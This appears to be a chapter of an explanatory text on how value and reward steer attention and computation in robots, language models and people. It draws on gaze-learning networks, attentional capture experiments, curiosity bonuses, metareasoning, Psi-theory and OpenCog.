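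Here R is the reward and b is the reward predicted by the network's learned value function. Suppose the preferred point is straight ahead, the network happens to look to the right, and it predicts a reward of 0.6. If its answer is correct, R − b is 0.4 and the preferred point moves right, and if the answer is wrong, R − b is −0.6 and the point moves left. If looking right leads to correct answers 80 per cent of the time, the average push is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2 to the right. The network learns where to look without a world model or an explicit estimate of the value of information.

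On small images of handwritten digits, the network had an error rate of 42.85 per cent after a single glimpse at a random place and 1.29 per cent after six glimpses. Some of that improvement came from seeing more of the digit. A harder test hid the digit at a random place in a larger image, among fragments of other digits. With eight glimpses, the network's error rate was 5.23 per cent, compared with 7.83 per cent for a convolutional network of about the same size that processed the whole image. Mnih and colleagues also trained a network to move a paddle and catch a falling ball. Although rewarded only for catches, it learned to follow the ball with its gaze and caught it about 85 per cent of the time.

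Those networks were tiny by current standards, and modern image models can handle far more clutter without taking glimpses. But a physical camera still has to point somewhere, and engineers now use reward to train robots to aim their cameras.

Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, mounted a swivelling camera at the base of a robot arm. People first operated the arm by remote control while a 360-degree camera filmed the scene. Software could use this film to reproduce what the swivelling camera would have seen in any direction. One controller learned from these views to copy the people's arm movements. A second controller moved the swivelling camera and received more reward the more closely the arm's predicted movements matched the real ones.

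The eye, a swivelling camera, learned to sweep back and forth in search of a towel, then to look for a bucket once the arm was grasping the towel. Kerr and colleagues also compared the eye with a camera on the arm's wrist in a task where the arm had to put an eraser on a shelf. In the ordinary version, the arm succeeded 100 per cent of the time with the wrist camera and 60 per cent with the eye. When someone moved the shelf after the arm had picked up the eraser, the success rate with the wrist camera fell to 10 per cent because it couldn't search for the shelf, while the arm succeeded every time with the eye.

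The eye also learned to search too little. Sometimes it looked left, saw no towel, and did not look right before the arm reached for an average position there. Few of the demonstrations had put the towel near the edges of the workspace, so a second look would usually have added little during training. Gaze trained by reward reflects how valuable information was in the training situations, which may differ from its value in use.

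*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) divides control of a robot's gaze between two controllers. One learns to fix the gaze on a named object, and the other learns to choose the object. To put a straw into a cup, the robot looks at the cup, then the straw, then the hole in the lid. The robot, which had no wrist cameras, was compared with a standard robot that did. On tasks where the wrist cameras had a clear view, the two performed about equally well (69 per cent success for the robot without them and 64 per cent for the standard robot). When objects in the gripper blocked the wrist cameras, the success rates were 48 and 22 per cent. Some of the advantage over a fixed view came from a separate change, describing hand movements relative to the point the robot was looking at, which by itself improved success in simulation by 20 per cent.

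In both systems, the eye's reward measures agreement with a human demonstrator. If the household robot's demonstrator had always used the far dock, the reward would not train its eye to check the near one, even though that look is worth 3.

An agent must also decide when to stop looking. Mnih and colleagues reported early signs that a network could learn this too. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) develops the idea in a system called AdaptiveNN, in which a policy network and a value network together choose each place to look and decide when the system has seen enough.

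### Attention to things that no longer pay

Reward can teach an agent to look at something that later stops being useful. The habit may then persist, as it does in people.

In *Value-driven attentional capture*, Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) asked 26 people to find a red or green circle among circles of other colours and report the direction of a line inside it. For half of the participants, a correct answer on a red circle paid 5 cents 80 per cent of the time and 1 cent otherwise. Green circles had the opposite odds, so red was worth 4.2 cents on average and green 1.8 cents. For the other half, green was worth more. Nobody told the participants the odds, and they learned them over 1,008 trials.

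The participants then did a different task for no reward. They looked for the one odd shape in a display, such as a diamond among circles, and the experimenters told them to ignore colour. The target was never red or green, so looking at a red or green shape did not help them find it. On half of the trials, one of the other shapes was red or green.

| Colour of the distracting shape | Average response time |
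|---|---|
| Neither red nor green | 665 ms |
| Formerly low reward | 673 ms |
| Formerly high reward | 681 ms |

The high-reward colour slowed people by 16 milliseconds, about 2 per cent, without making them less accurate. The delay was just as large in a second group after only 240 training trials, and it remained when 19 of its members returned 4 to 21 days later. People also took 66 milliseconds longer to respond when the next target appeared where a high-reward shape had just been than when it appeared elsewhere, which suggests that the distracting shape had drawn their attention.

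In a control experiment, ten people did the same training for a flat fee, and the old target colours didn't slow them afterwards. The sample was small, and critics questioned whether reward was responsible. Sha and Jiang reported in 2016 that former target colours were equally distracting after paid and unpaid training. Later experiments with 40 people in each group supported the original result. The high-reward colour slowed people by 10 milliseconds, and unpaid training had no such effect.

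Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2024), in *On the reliability of value-modulated attentional capture*, found a similar effect in 182 people online. In their version, the rewarded colour appeared only on distracting shapes, never on the target, and signalled that a fast answer would earn ten times the usual points. People still responded 14 milliseconds more slowly when they saw the high-reward colour than the low-reward one. The difference persisted through 288 further trials without points.

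The effect seems to be real on average, but response times are a poor way to measure it in an individual. Garre-Frutos and colleagues cite two earlier studies that tested the same people twice and found correlations of only 0.12 and 0.09 between their response-time scores. In one of the studies, eye movements gave a correlation of 0.80. Researchers have linked this kind of distraction to addiction and other conditions, but such links are hard to establish if a person's score changes so much from one test to the next.

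How long the distraction lasts may depend on the task. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, found that reward made a visually striking distractor more distracting, but this effect faded over several hundred trials. Milner, MacLean and Giesbrecht (2023), in *The persistence of value-driven attention capture is task-dependent*, ran five experiments on the question, each with a test a week after training.

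*The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention also affects which values people learn. In the experiment, 153 people searched for a diamond while a coloured circle served as a distractor.

The circle's colour determined how many points a fast answer could earn, but nobody told the participants this. Occasionally, half of them had to report the colour of the circle they had just seen, and the other half which side it had been on. The high-reward colour slowed the first group by 10.4 milliseconds more than the low-reward colour did. In the second group the difference was only 1.2 milliseconds, which could easily have been chance. Each millisecond was worth a point on high-reward trials, so the first group lost about ten points to distraction on each of them.

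The two groups had about equal knowledge of which colour paid more, so this knowledge doesn't explain the difference between them. The evidence that the groups differed is moderate (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test that the researchers chose in advance). The result fits Simon's claim that motivation shapes learning by directing attention, and suggests that attention in turn shapes what becomes motivating.

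A household robot could develop the same habit. If its camera had learned to turn towards the dock's green light, it might keep doing so even when the battery was full and looking had no value. The advantage of the habit is that turning towards a familiar colour takes much less computation than working out the value of each look. An agent that knows its own habits can work around them. Bello and Bridewell give the example of someone who wants to eat healthily and moves the doughnuts out of sight.

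### Curiosity as a reward for looking

A new robot has never charged its battery or finished a table, so it has no rewards from which to learn where to look. It can't calculate the value of information either, because it doesn't yet know that docks exist. Engineers can get it started with a curiosity bonus, a built-in reward for observations that might improve its world model.

The simplest bonus is the world model's prediction error:

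total reward = task reward + β × (what the robot saw − what it predicted)²

The designer chooses β, which sets how much curiosity counts. As the robot explores a room, its predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so it moves on to the next room. Curiosity bonuses helped with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points. In 2018, an OpenAI program with a related bonus beat the average human score without seeing any human play.

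The bonus fails when the robot can't learn to predict something, however long it watches. The best forecast for a pixel that is black (0) or white (1) at random is 0.5, which always leaves a squared error of 0.25. The robot would therefore keep getting the bonus for looking at the screen in the hallway. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

One partial solution is to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. Deepak Pathak and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), trained a network to infer which action the agent had taken between two successive images. The network didn't need to represent details unrelated to the agent's actions, so errors in predicting those details added little to the bonus. Their agent could still explore when random noise covered part of its view.

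This solution fails when the agent has a remote control. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel to a random picture. The agent's own actions could then produce endless surprises. It learned to reach the end of the maze much more slowly than without the television, although some runs got there eventually.

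In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another solution, which is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. Suppose the robot looks several times at an unfamiliar hallway and at the random screen. Its predictions improve only for the hallway, so it is rewarded only for looking there.

| Look | Hallway: error | Hallway: improvement | Screen: error | Screen: improvement |
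|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 5 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

When the bonus is for prediction error, the robot gets more reward for looking at the screen than at the hallway from the second look onwards. Rewarding improvement in its predictions instead gives it nothing for looking at the screen, but some reward for looking at the hallway until it has learned what is there.

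Kuno Kim, Megumi Sano and colleagues tested this kind of reward on gaze in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020). Their simulated agent could turn to look at objects that moved at random, repeated a simple pattern, or behaved more like animals or people. The agent earned a reward when its current world model predicted better than an older version of that model. It spent more time looking at complex movements that it could learn to predict, and it built a better world model than agents with several other curiosity rewards.

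Measuring improvement is harder than the table suggests. Real errors vary from one look to the next, so the agent could mistake a chance drop from 5.3 to 4.8 on the screen for learning. It has to average over many looks, which makes it slower to notice real progress.

Even a perfect measure of learning progress can't replace the value of information. Whether the near dock is free is a coin toss, like a pixel on the screen. Once the robot has learned that the odds are even, looking again doesn't improve its world model's general predictions, so the learning-progress bonus falls to zero. But each look before a trip is still worth 3, because the robot needs to know whether the dock is free today.

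### Giving curiosity a direction

A curiosity bonus also doesn't distinguish useful knowledge from useless knowledge. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that an agent with only a curiosity drive might spend forever studying the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. It could even ignore the world and keep finding new regularities in its head by running Rule 110, a simple procedure that generates endlessly complicated patterns. Rewarding learning progress doesn't prevent this, because the agent would be learning.

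Byrnes therefore suggests that an agent that learns from scratch may also need a built-in pull towards certain subjects, such as people, language or technology. Newborns' attention to faces and speech would be an example. He isn't sure that artificial agents need one, and he thinks both this pull and the curiosity drive may matter only early in training. An experienced agent trying to invent a better solar cell can seek out surprises as a means to that end, much like the robot's look down the hallway, because it has learned that they help.

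Some evidence suggests that an agent can acquire such interests without a specific built-in pull. AdaptiveNN trained only on recognising objects, but it tended to look at faces, hands and human bodies. In Kim and Sano's simulation, the reward for learning progress was enough to make the agent favour lifelike movement. Neither result fully answers Byrnes's objection, because people had chosen the images and labels that AdaptiveNN learned from, and the simulated room had no clouds. Similarly, V-JEPA 2 didn't need a drive to look at people, because the people who filmed its training videos had already decided where to point the camera.

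Engineers sometimes train a robot to look at particular things. Kerr and colleagues first rewarded their robot's eye for finding objects in still images, then trained it based on the arm's success. On the towel task, the robot succeeded in 72 per cent of trials with this preparation and 62 per cent without it. The margins of error were about 13 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Without the preparation, the eye still learned to search, but the arm grasped less well. *Fast Human Attention Prediction for Fixation-guided Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026) describes a more direct method for a simulated flying robot. A network predicts where a person would look, and the robot's training encourages it to turn its camera there while it flies to its goal and avoids obstacles.

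A built-in pull is itself a reward, so it can compete with the agent's other goals. If the household robot earned 0.1 for every second it kept a face in view, 50 seconds of staring would earn as much as a clean table. Its designer could reduce the bonus as the robot learned, or give it only early in training. The designer would also need to take care with the face detector, since with a simple one the robot would also earn the bonus for watching a newsreader on television.

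## How value divides limited processing among competing demands

The robot's processor has the same kind of limit as its camera. While the robot simulates one plan, it can't use that computing time to simulate another or to check for obstacles, so it has to choose what to think about and when to stop. Choosing well can save a lot of computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) compares the chess computer Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov, who played almost as well while evaluating about three a second.

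### What another simulation is worth

Suppose the robot has two plans for cleaning the flat before its owner gets home. Plan A is worth 5. Plan B has a one-in-four chance of being worth 8 and is otherwise worth about 2.7, so its average worth is about 4. One more simulation would show which value is correct. If the robot acts now, it chooses plan A and gets 5. If it runs the simulation first, it has a one-in-four chance of finding that plan B is worth 8 and gaining 3 by switching. Otherwise it keeps plan A and gains nothing. The simulation is therefore worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

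This is the value of computation:

value of computation = expected value of the best choice after computing − value of the best choice now

The robot should run the simulation if doing so uses time and charge worth 0.2, but should start cleaning if it uses 1. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who developed the theory around 1990, defined a computation's value as its benefit minus the value of the resources it uses, so in their version an agent should stop thinking when no computation has a positive value.

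The formula for the value of a simulation has the same form as the one for the value of a look, but a look gives the robot new information about the world, while a simulation only works out what its world model already implies. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) calls the result an internal piece of information. A robot with unlimited computing power would never have to give up other processing to get one.

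Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the theory to the board game Othello. Their program treated each step of its search as a decision and took the steps with the highest estimated value first. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same rule to evaluate positions.

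### Why the exact calculation costs too much

As a shortcut, the Othello program valued each step as if it were the last one before the move. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general. An example from Callaway and colleagues shows that it can fail for the same reason that valuing each look separately can fail.

An emergency manager has to decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado arrives. Evacuating costs 1, and staying costs 20 if the tornado hits the city hard. The chance of a hard hit is 10 per cent at first, so staying would cost 2 on average and the manager plans to evacuate. In Callaway and colleagues' model, one simulation in which the city escapes lowers the chance to 5 per cent. Staying now costs 1 on average, the same as evacuating, so the simulation has saved nothing. A second such result lowers the chance to 3.3 per cent and the average cost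 of staying to 0.67. The probability of getting both results is 85.5 per cent, so the pair of simulations saves about 0.29 on average.

An exact method would have to evaluate whole sequences of computations. Ten possible simulations can be run in 3,628,800 different orders, not counting the different results each might produce.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) analyses this problem for agents that are penalised for time spent planning, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. It shows that finding the best way to divide time between thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem. This limits the extra work, but the original problem already takes too much computation to solve fully. The rover would also have to decide how long to spend deciding how long to think, and so on without end. To find out exactly what more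 planning would achieve, it might have to run its planner to completion, and by then it would no longer need to decide whether to keep planning.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, respond by changing what the designer optimises. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on the same hardware in the same environment. The designer looks for the best program once, so the agent no longer has to find the best sequence of thoughts for every decision. They show how to build such programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as the example.

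Simon's interrupt at 6 per cent charge could be part of a bounded-optimal program, but only in a suitable environment. If the dock were eight minutes away, the robot would run out of charge before reaching it.

### Approximations that pay for themselves

Some methods choose what to think about fairly well, though not perfectly, using little computation. The shortcut in the Othello program is one. Another, which Callaway and colleagues call the blinkered approximation, considers longer sequences of computations, but only about one option at a time, and compares that option with the best alternative.

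Callaway and colleagues' own method learns from practice. It starts from the fact that the benefit of thinking as long as is worthwhile must lie somewhere between the benefit of one more step and the benefit of knowing everything. The program therefore estimates the value of a computation, after its cost, with a weighted mixture:

w₁ × (value of one more step) + w₂ × (value of knowing everything) + w₃ × (value of knowing everything relevant to this computation) − w₄ × (cost)

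The first three weights add up to 1. The program tries different weights on practice problems and keeps those that earn the most after paying for the thinking. In one test, it had to choose among two to five options with unknown chances of success. In another, it had to plan a path through a branching tree in which each place held a hidden gain or loss. These are the average scores, after subtracting the cost of thinking:

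| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a path (per move) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | – |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned mixture | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One step at a time | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always think as long as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The last column has no figure for the best possible method because computing it for the larger trees would have taken more than six hours. On small trees, the learned mixture reached 98.4 per cent of the best possible score. Thinking as long as possible did worst in both tests, and in the second the penalty for thinking was far greater than the value of any path. Callaway and colleagues also trained a general-purpose neural network on the first test. It scored 0.58 even after more than 200,000 practice problems, so the improvement came from the mixture and not merely from learning.

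These scores leave out the time spent choosing what to compute. In a separate test with tornado simulations that took between 15 minutes and 16 hours each, choosing the next simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds, so the time spent choosing hardly mattered. But if one of the robot's simulations takes a millisecond and choosing it takes another, the robot can run 500 well-chosen simulations in a second or 1,000 arbitrary ones, and the arbitrary ones might be better. Callaway and colleagues found that choosing remains useful as long as the computations take much longer than choosing them.

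### Mental effort as an investment

Psychologists use a similar calculation to explain how hard people concentrate. According to the theory called expected value of control, people choose the level of mental effort that gives the best payoff after subtracting what the effort costs them. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* writes this as

U(f) = V_c × P(f) + V_e × (1 − P(f)) − η × f

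where f is the amount of effort, P(f) is the estimated chance of a correct answer, V_c and V_e are the values of a correct answer and an error, and η is the cost of each unit of effort. Suppose an error is worth 0 and each unit of effort costs 1.

| Effort | Chance of a correct answer | Net value if the reward is 10 | Net value if the reward is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 2.75 |
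| 2 | 0.88 | 6.8 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 6.2 | 1.60 |

The best level of effort is 2 units for the larger reward and 1 for the smaller. If effort had no effect on the outcome, the best level would be 0 for either reward. So the theory predicts that people respond to both the size of the reward and how much difference their effort makes.

Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, separated reward from efficacy using the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. Before each word, a cue showed whether the reward would be 10 cents or a dollar, and whether it would depend on a fast and correct answer or on a weighted coin flip. The experimenters adjusted the coin so that the average reward was the same in both cases.

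In the first experiment, with 21 people, correct answers came about 15 milliseconds sooner when performance mattered and about 10 milliseconds sooner for the larger reward. In the second, with 44 people, the differences were about 6 and 5 milliseconds. People did not become less accurate in either experiment. In the second experiment, and in a third with 35 people and four levels of each factor, the reward also made more difference when performance mattered, as the theory predicts. The first experiment didn't show this clearly.

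The effects were small but consistent, while the physical measurements were more mixed. Electrical activity in the brain just before the word appeared reflected the combination of reward and efficacy, but the p-value (0.046) was just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Frömer and colleagues had expected pupils to widen with both factors, but reward had no effect on pupil size, and pupils were smaller when performance mattered.

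Adjusting effort may itself take effort. Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, ran four experiments with cues about the coming reward and difficulty. Each cue applied only to the next trial in two experiments, and to the next six trials in the other two. A high reward improved performance only when the cue applied to six trials. Kukkonen and colleagues conclude that changing one's level of effort takes effort that the benefit on a single trial doesn't justify. This is a human counterpart of Lin's problem, in which deciding how much to think uses up resources. Frömer and colleagues' participants did adjust to cues that changed on every trial, perhaps because a dollar was at stake, whereas the larger reward in Kukkonen and colleagues' dot-motion task was 5 pence.

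Other findings suggest that the formula leaves something out. In *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, people became less willing to exert mental effort when they lost control over the outcome, and more willing when they regained it, as the theory predicts. But when rewards were generous, people with few symptoms of depression kept trying even without control. *Distinct roles of anterior cingulate and subcortical regions supporting effort evaluation* also notes that people sometimes prefer effort to idleness, which would require a negative η.

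Researchers also disagree about where the brain does the calculation. The theory places it in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. In 2020, Eliana Vassena and colleagues reported that a rival theory based on surprise matched activity there better. They scanned people who had 750 milliseconds to choose between two pairs of images with known values, and concluded that people accepted weaker evidence when the choice was hard.

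In *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026) reanalysed the data and found other explanations for this pattern, including that people demand less evidence as the deadline approaches. They also objected that, in the version of the theory Vassena and colleagues had tested, a person who knew the values well enough to adjust the decision would already know the answer. Shenhav helped to develop the original theory, so he is partly defending his own work, but the objection is a good one. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025) argue that neither theory explains all the imaging results. They propose a model that learns from surprise how much control to apply, and report that it matches three kinds of experiment.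 The evidence that people match their effort to its payoff doesn't depend on which account of the anterior cingulate cortex is right.

### Urges that compete for control

Some designers let an agent's needs directly determine how it allocates thought, so the agent doesn't have to estimate the value of each computation. The best-known example is Psi-theory, by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Each need has a set point, and any deviation from it produces a proportional urge. The needs include bodily ones such as food, a social need for acceptance, and two cognitive ones, to reduce uncertainty and to be competent. An urge combined with a goal that would satisfy it forms a motive.

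Several motives can be active at once, but only one at a time controls behaviour. The choice depends on how strong each urge is and how likely the agent is to satisfy it. Suppose a robot multiplies the two. Its urge to charge is 6, but someone may have locked the kitchen door, so it has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the dock. Its urge to clean the table is 4, with a 90 per cent chance of success. Charging scores 3 and cleaning scores 3.6, so the robot cleans the table.

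Competing urges can make an agent dither between tasks. Suppose the robot's urge to clean the kitchen is 5.0, its urge to clean the hall is 4.8, and each minute of cleaning lowers the urge for that room by 0.5. After one minute the kitchen urge is 4.5, so the robot leaves for the hall. After a minute there the hall urge is 4.3, so it drives back to the kitchen. If this continued, the robot would spend most of the day travelling between the two rooms.

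Psi-theory prevents this with a selection threshold, a bonus for whichever motive is already in control. If the threshold is 2, the robot stays in the kitchen for five minutes, until the kitchen urge plus 2 falls below 4.8. If the threshold is too high, the robot keeps wiping while its battery runs down, so Dörner lets the threshold vary with the urgency of the need.

The threshold is one of several modulators, settings that change how the agent thinks across all its tasks. Arousal sets the agent's readiness to act. The securing threshold sets how often it stops to check its surroundings. The resolution level sets how much detail it uses when it perceives, remembers and plans. A robot rushing to its dock with a nearly flat battery could lower its resolution and look only for walls and the dock. It would save computation without estimating the value of inspecting each crumb on the floor, but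 it might miss a toy left in its path. In Dörner's theory, an emotion is a particular combination of these settings, together with pleasure or distress and the current urges.

Joscha Bach turned the theory into a software architecture called MicroPsi, which he began publishing in 2003. Researchers have also used it to control robots. The theory is hard to test because it has many adjustable quantities and most of its predictions concern the direction of an effect, not its size. Researchers have adjusted the emotional part to reproduce the behaviour of people with different personalities, which shows that the model is flexible. However, a model with enough settings can match many patterns, including wrong ones.

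### Importance as a currency

After one motive has won control, the agent still has a great deal to think about. OpenCog, an open-source project to build general artificial intelligence, stores knowledge as a network of small items called Atoms. Each Atom has a number for short-term importance, which helps determine whether it gets processing time, and another for long-term importance, which helps determine whether it stays in the computer's working memory (*Patterns of Cognition*, 2021).

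The system treats both numbers as currencies. When one Atom passes short-term importance to a linked Atom, the first Atom's balance falls by the same amount. Suppose the robot's Atom for "battery low" has 10 units. It passes 5 to "dock", and "dock" passes 2 to "kitchen door". The balances are now 5, 3 and 2. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a newer version of the project, explains that the designers can set a threshold for the "attentional focus". With a threshold of 3, "battery low" and "dock" would be in focus and "kitchen door" would not. The fact that the door sticks could still have high long-term importance, which would keep the fact in memory for a later trip.

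Because total importance stays fixed during these transfers, one Atom can gain importance only if others lose it. The transfers follow links, which are only a rough guide to usefulness. If "dock" has a stronger link to "green light" than to "kitchen door", the robot may think about the light while it drives towards a closed door. *Patterns of Cognition* says that calculating the best allocation would be "insanely expensive", so OpenCog spreads importance through the network as a rough approximation that needs much less computation. Researchers ran practical experiments with this mechanism on the older version of OpenCog.

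### Scheduling thought against a deadline

Ranking thoughts by value decides which come first, but it doesn't ensure that they finish in time. Helgi Páll Helgason, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, made time limits central to a design for attention in general-purpose AI. In *Towards a General Attention Mechanism for Embedded Intelligent Systems* (2014), Helgason, Thórisson and colleagues argue that a system has to select processes as well as information, because it could process the same camera image in a vast number of ways, most of them useless. They criticise several earlier architectures for making these choices without accounting for how much computing capacity is free.

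In their design, each piece of data has a priority called saliency, and each process has one called activation. The system runs the most active processes on the most salient data that fit them. Three components adjust the priorities at the same time.

The goal-driven component turns each goal or prediction into a pattern and raises the saliency of matching data. If the robot's goal is to reach the dock, data about the dock becomes more salient. The novelty-driven component boosts the saliency of data the system has rarely encountered, so the robot can detect a falling vase while it is processing data about the dock. This boost shrinks with repetition, so a ticking clock soon stops standing out. The third component records which processes helped to achieve which goals. When a new goal resembles an old one, it activates the processes that helped before.

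The novelty component could have trouble with the screen of random pixels, because every picture on it is new. Helgason and colleagues suggest sorting data into categories and counting how often each category appears. This would help if the system learned to put all the random pictures in one category.

To meet deadlines, the design keeps every process short and roughly equal in duration. If each takes 5 milliseconds, the robot can stop after any of them, and it can predict that ten will fit before it has to brake in 50 milliseconds. A route-planning process that took two seconds would keep it from braking in time. The system must also balance pursuing its goals against staying alert to the unexpected. Helgason and colleagues argue that it has to learn this balance from experience, since the right one depends on the situation.

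The attention mechanism is a proposed design without a full implementation, although earlier systems had used its basic principles. Helgason (2013) evaluates it by analysis and conceptual argument in his doctoral thesis, *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The design identifies problems that a working robot would have to solve, but it does not show how well this solution would perform.

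### Urges in a conversation

The most recent descendant of Psi-theory is for agents that talk. In June 2026, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, replaced bodily needs with needs such as competence, less uncertainty, a good relationship with the user, care for the user and staying within legitimate limits. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, and the urge for need i is

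uᵢ = ωᵢ × φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the target and ωᵢ is the importance of the need. Mikeda and Goertzel call nᵢ a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if nᵢ is the current level, because otherwise a larger deficit would produce a weaker urge. The function φᵢ is a curve, possibly S-shaped, that makes large gaps count for much more than small ones. With one such curve, 1/(1 + e^(5 − gap)), a gap of 2 gives about 0.05 and a gap of 5 gives 0.5, so a gap two and a half times as large produces an urge more than ten times as strong.

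The urges and needs then set six modulators:

| Modulator | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Valence | How positive or negative the agent's thinking is |
| Arousal | Speed of processing and readiness to act |
| Dominance | Whether the agent tends to approach or avoid |
| Resolution level | Detail against speed in perception, memory and planning |
| Focus | How firmly the agent keeps to its current goals |
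| Exteroception | Attention to the user against attention to its own thoughts |

The resolution level rises when the urges are strong but not urgent, because the agent then has a reason to think carefully and the time to do it.

To choose a reply, the agent combines a fast judgment based on its most pressing need with a slower one that weighs all its goals:

preference = λ × fast preference + (1 − λ) × slow preference

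Urgency and arousal raise λ, and ambiguity and risk lower it. Suppose a user is upset, and the fast judgment gives comforting words a preference of 0.8 and a question 0.2, while the slow judgment gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If λ is 0.7, the agent prefers comforting words by 0.65 to 0.35, but if λ is 0.2, it prefers the question by 0.60 to 0.40. As written, the formula needs both judgments every time, so it changes the agent's behaviour without saving any computation. To save any, the agent would have to skip the slow judgment whenever λ was close to 1.

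The scoring rule behind the slow judgment also gives objections less force than Mikeda and Goertzel intend. They want a serious objection, especially one about safety or legitimacy, to work almost like a veto. But in their formula, an objection reduces only the score for the goal it belongs to, and the agent then adds up the scores for all its goals. Suppose a reply scores 0.8 on each of three equally weighted goals, for a total of 2.4. A complete objection under legitimacy removes 0.8, and the remaining 1.6 could still beat a harmless reply that scored 1.5. To work as a veto, a complete objection would have to multiply the whole total by zero.

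Mikeda and Goertzel report no experiments and say that the architecture is not a complete implemented system. They illustrate it with two imagined agents, a meditation companion and a research assistant. When a user asks the research assistant for a broad summary of work on sleep and memory, its urge to reduce uncertainty leads it to ask what the user needs before it searches. This is sensible, since one question can prevent many misdirected searches, but Mikeda and Goertzel wrote the outcome themselves. They would need to build the agent and compare it with an ordinary language model to find out whether the urges and modulators add anything.

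### How long a language model should think

A language model uses computation mainly by writing tokens (words or parts of words), so reasoning at length before it answers takes more time and money. An ordinary model has no urges that signal when to stop. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to the choice of how long to reason.

A developer can teach the model to decide whether to reason before answering by rewarding correct answers and penalising length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.05. On an easy question, the model is right 90 per cent of the time if it answers immediately and 92 per cent of the time after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, so reasoning lowers its average reward from 0.90 to 0.82. On a hard question, the same amount of reasoning raises its accuracy from 20 to 70 per cent and its average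 reward from 0.20 to 0.60. The model can therefore learn to answer easy questions immediately and reason about hard ones, provided that it can tell early on which kind it has.

The result depends heavily on the penalty for using tokens. At 0.30 per thousand tokens, reasoning about the hard question would earn only 0.10, and training would push the model towards a quick answer that is wrong four times out of five. The right penalty depends on how much the developer or the user cares about accuracy compared with time and money, rather than on any fact about the question.

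Agents that use tools have more to choose between. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) describes an agent that operates programs through what appears on the screen. The paper applies the same comparison of benefit and cost to reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and checking results, all of which add to the delay. A tool can click a button as well as return an answer, and the cost of a click can include its effects on the world. If the household robot pushed the kitchen door to check whether it was open, it would have to count the chance of waking the baby as well as the charge it used. The paper uses the theory as a way of thinking about the design, and separately specifies the rules that run the agent.

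Attention in a transformer language model sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Engineers sometimes use these attention weights to decide which tokens to keep in memory, much as OpenCog uses long-term importance. But *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) warns that "attention is not economic value". A safety rule near the start of the instructions can matter a great deal even if its influence on later tokens is indirect. For example, the instruction "never block the front door" might receive little weight while the robot plans a route through the kitchen. Deleting it then to save memory might cause no trouble until the robot parked in the hallway, where it could block the door.

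Some developers train a separate small model to predict which tokens matter, but its predictions are only as good as its training target. A model trained to preserve the quality of the next answer hasn't learned how much a delay harms the user or how important a rarely needed safety rule is.

When a developer trains a model to limit its own reasoning, the model itself, not a separate controller, determines when to stop, and changing the penalty for each token means retraining it. An instruction such as "use at most five searches" is easier to change, but the model still has to count its searches and stop at the limit.

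OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a separate controller, a router that sent each request either to a fast model or to one that reasoned for longer. Engineers can retrain such a router without changing either model. But a router that chooses before the reasoning starts can't use information that emerges during it, such as an early sign that plan B might be worth 8.

A still simpler controller is a program that counts tool calls and stops the agent at ten. It is reliable because the model can't override it. It will stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, but also one whose eleventh call would have finished the job, because it doesn't estimate what each call is worth.

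## Whether prediction and value can be kept apart

So far, the robot's designer has been able to change its rewards without changing its world model. This may not always work, for three reasons. An agent's values determine which data its model learns from. Some of the most efficient models leave out whatever doesn't affect reward. And active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats values as a kind of prediction. These reasons may count against treating prediction and value as separate functions (two different jobs), separate modules (two parts that an engineer can replace one at a time), or both.

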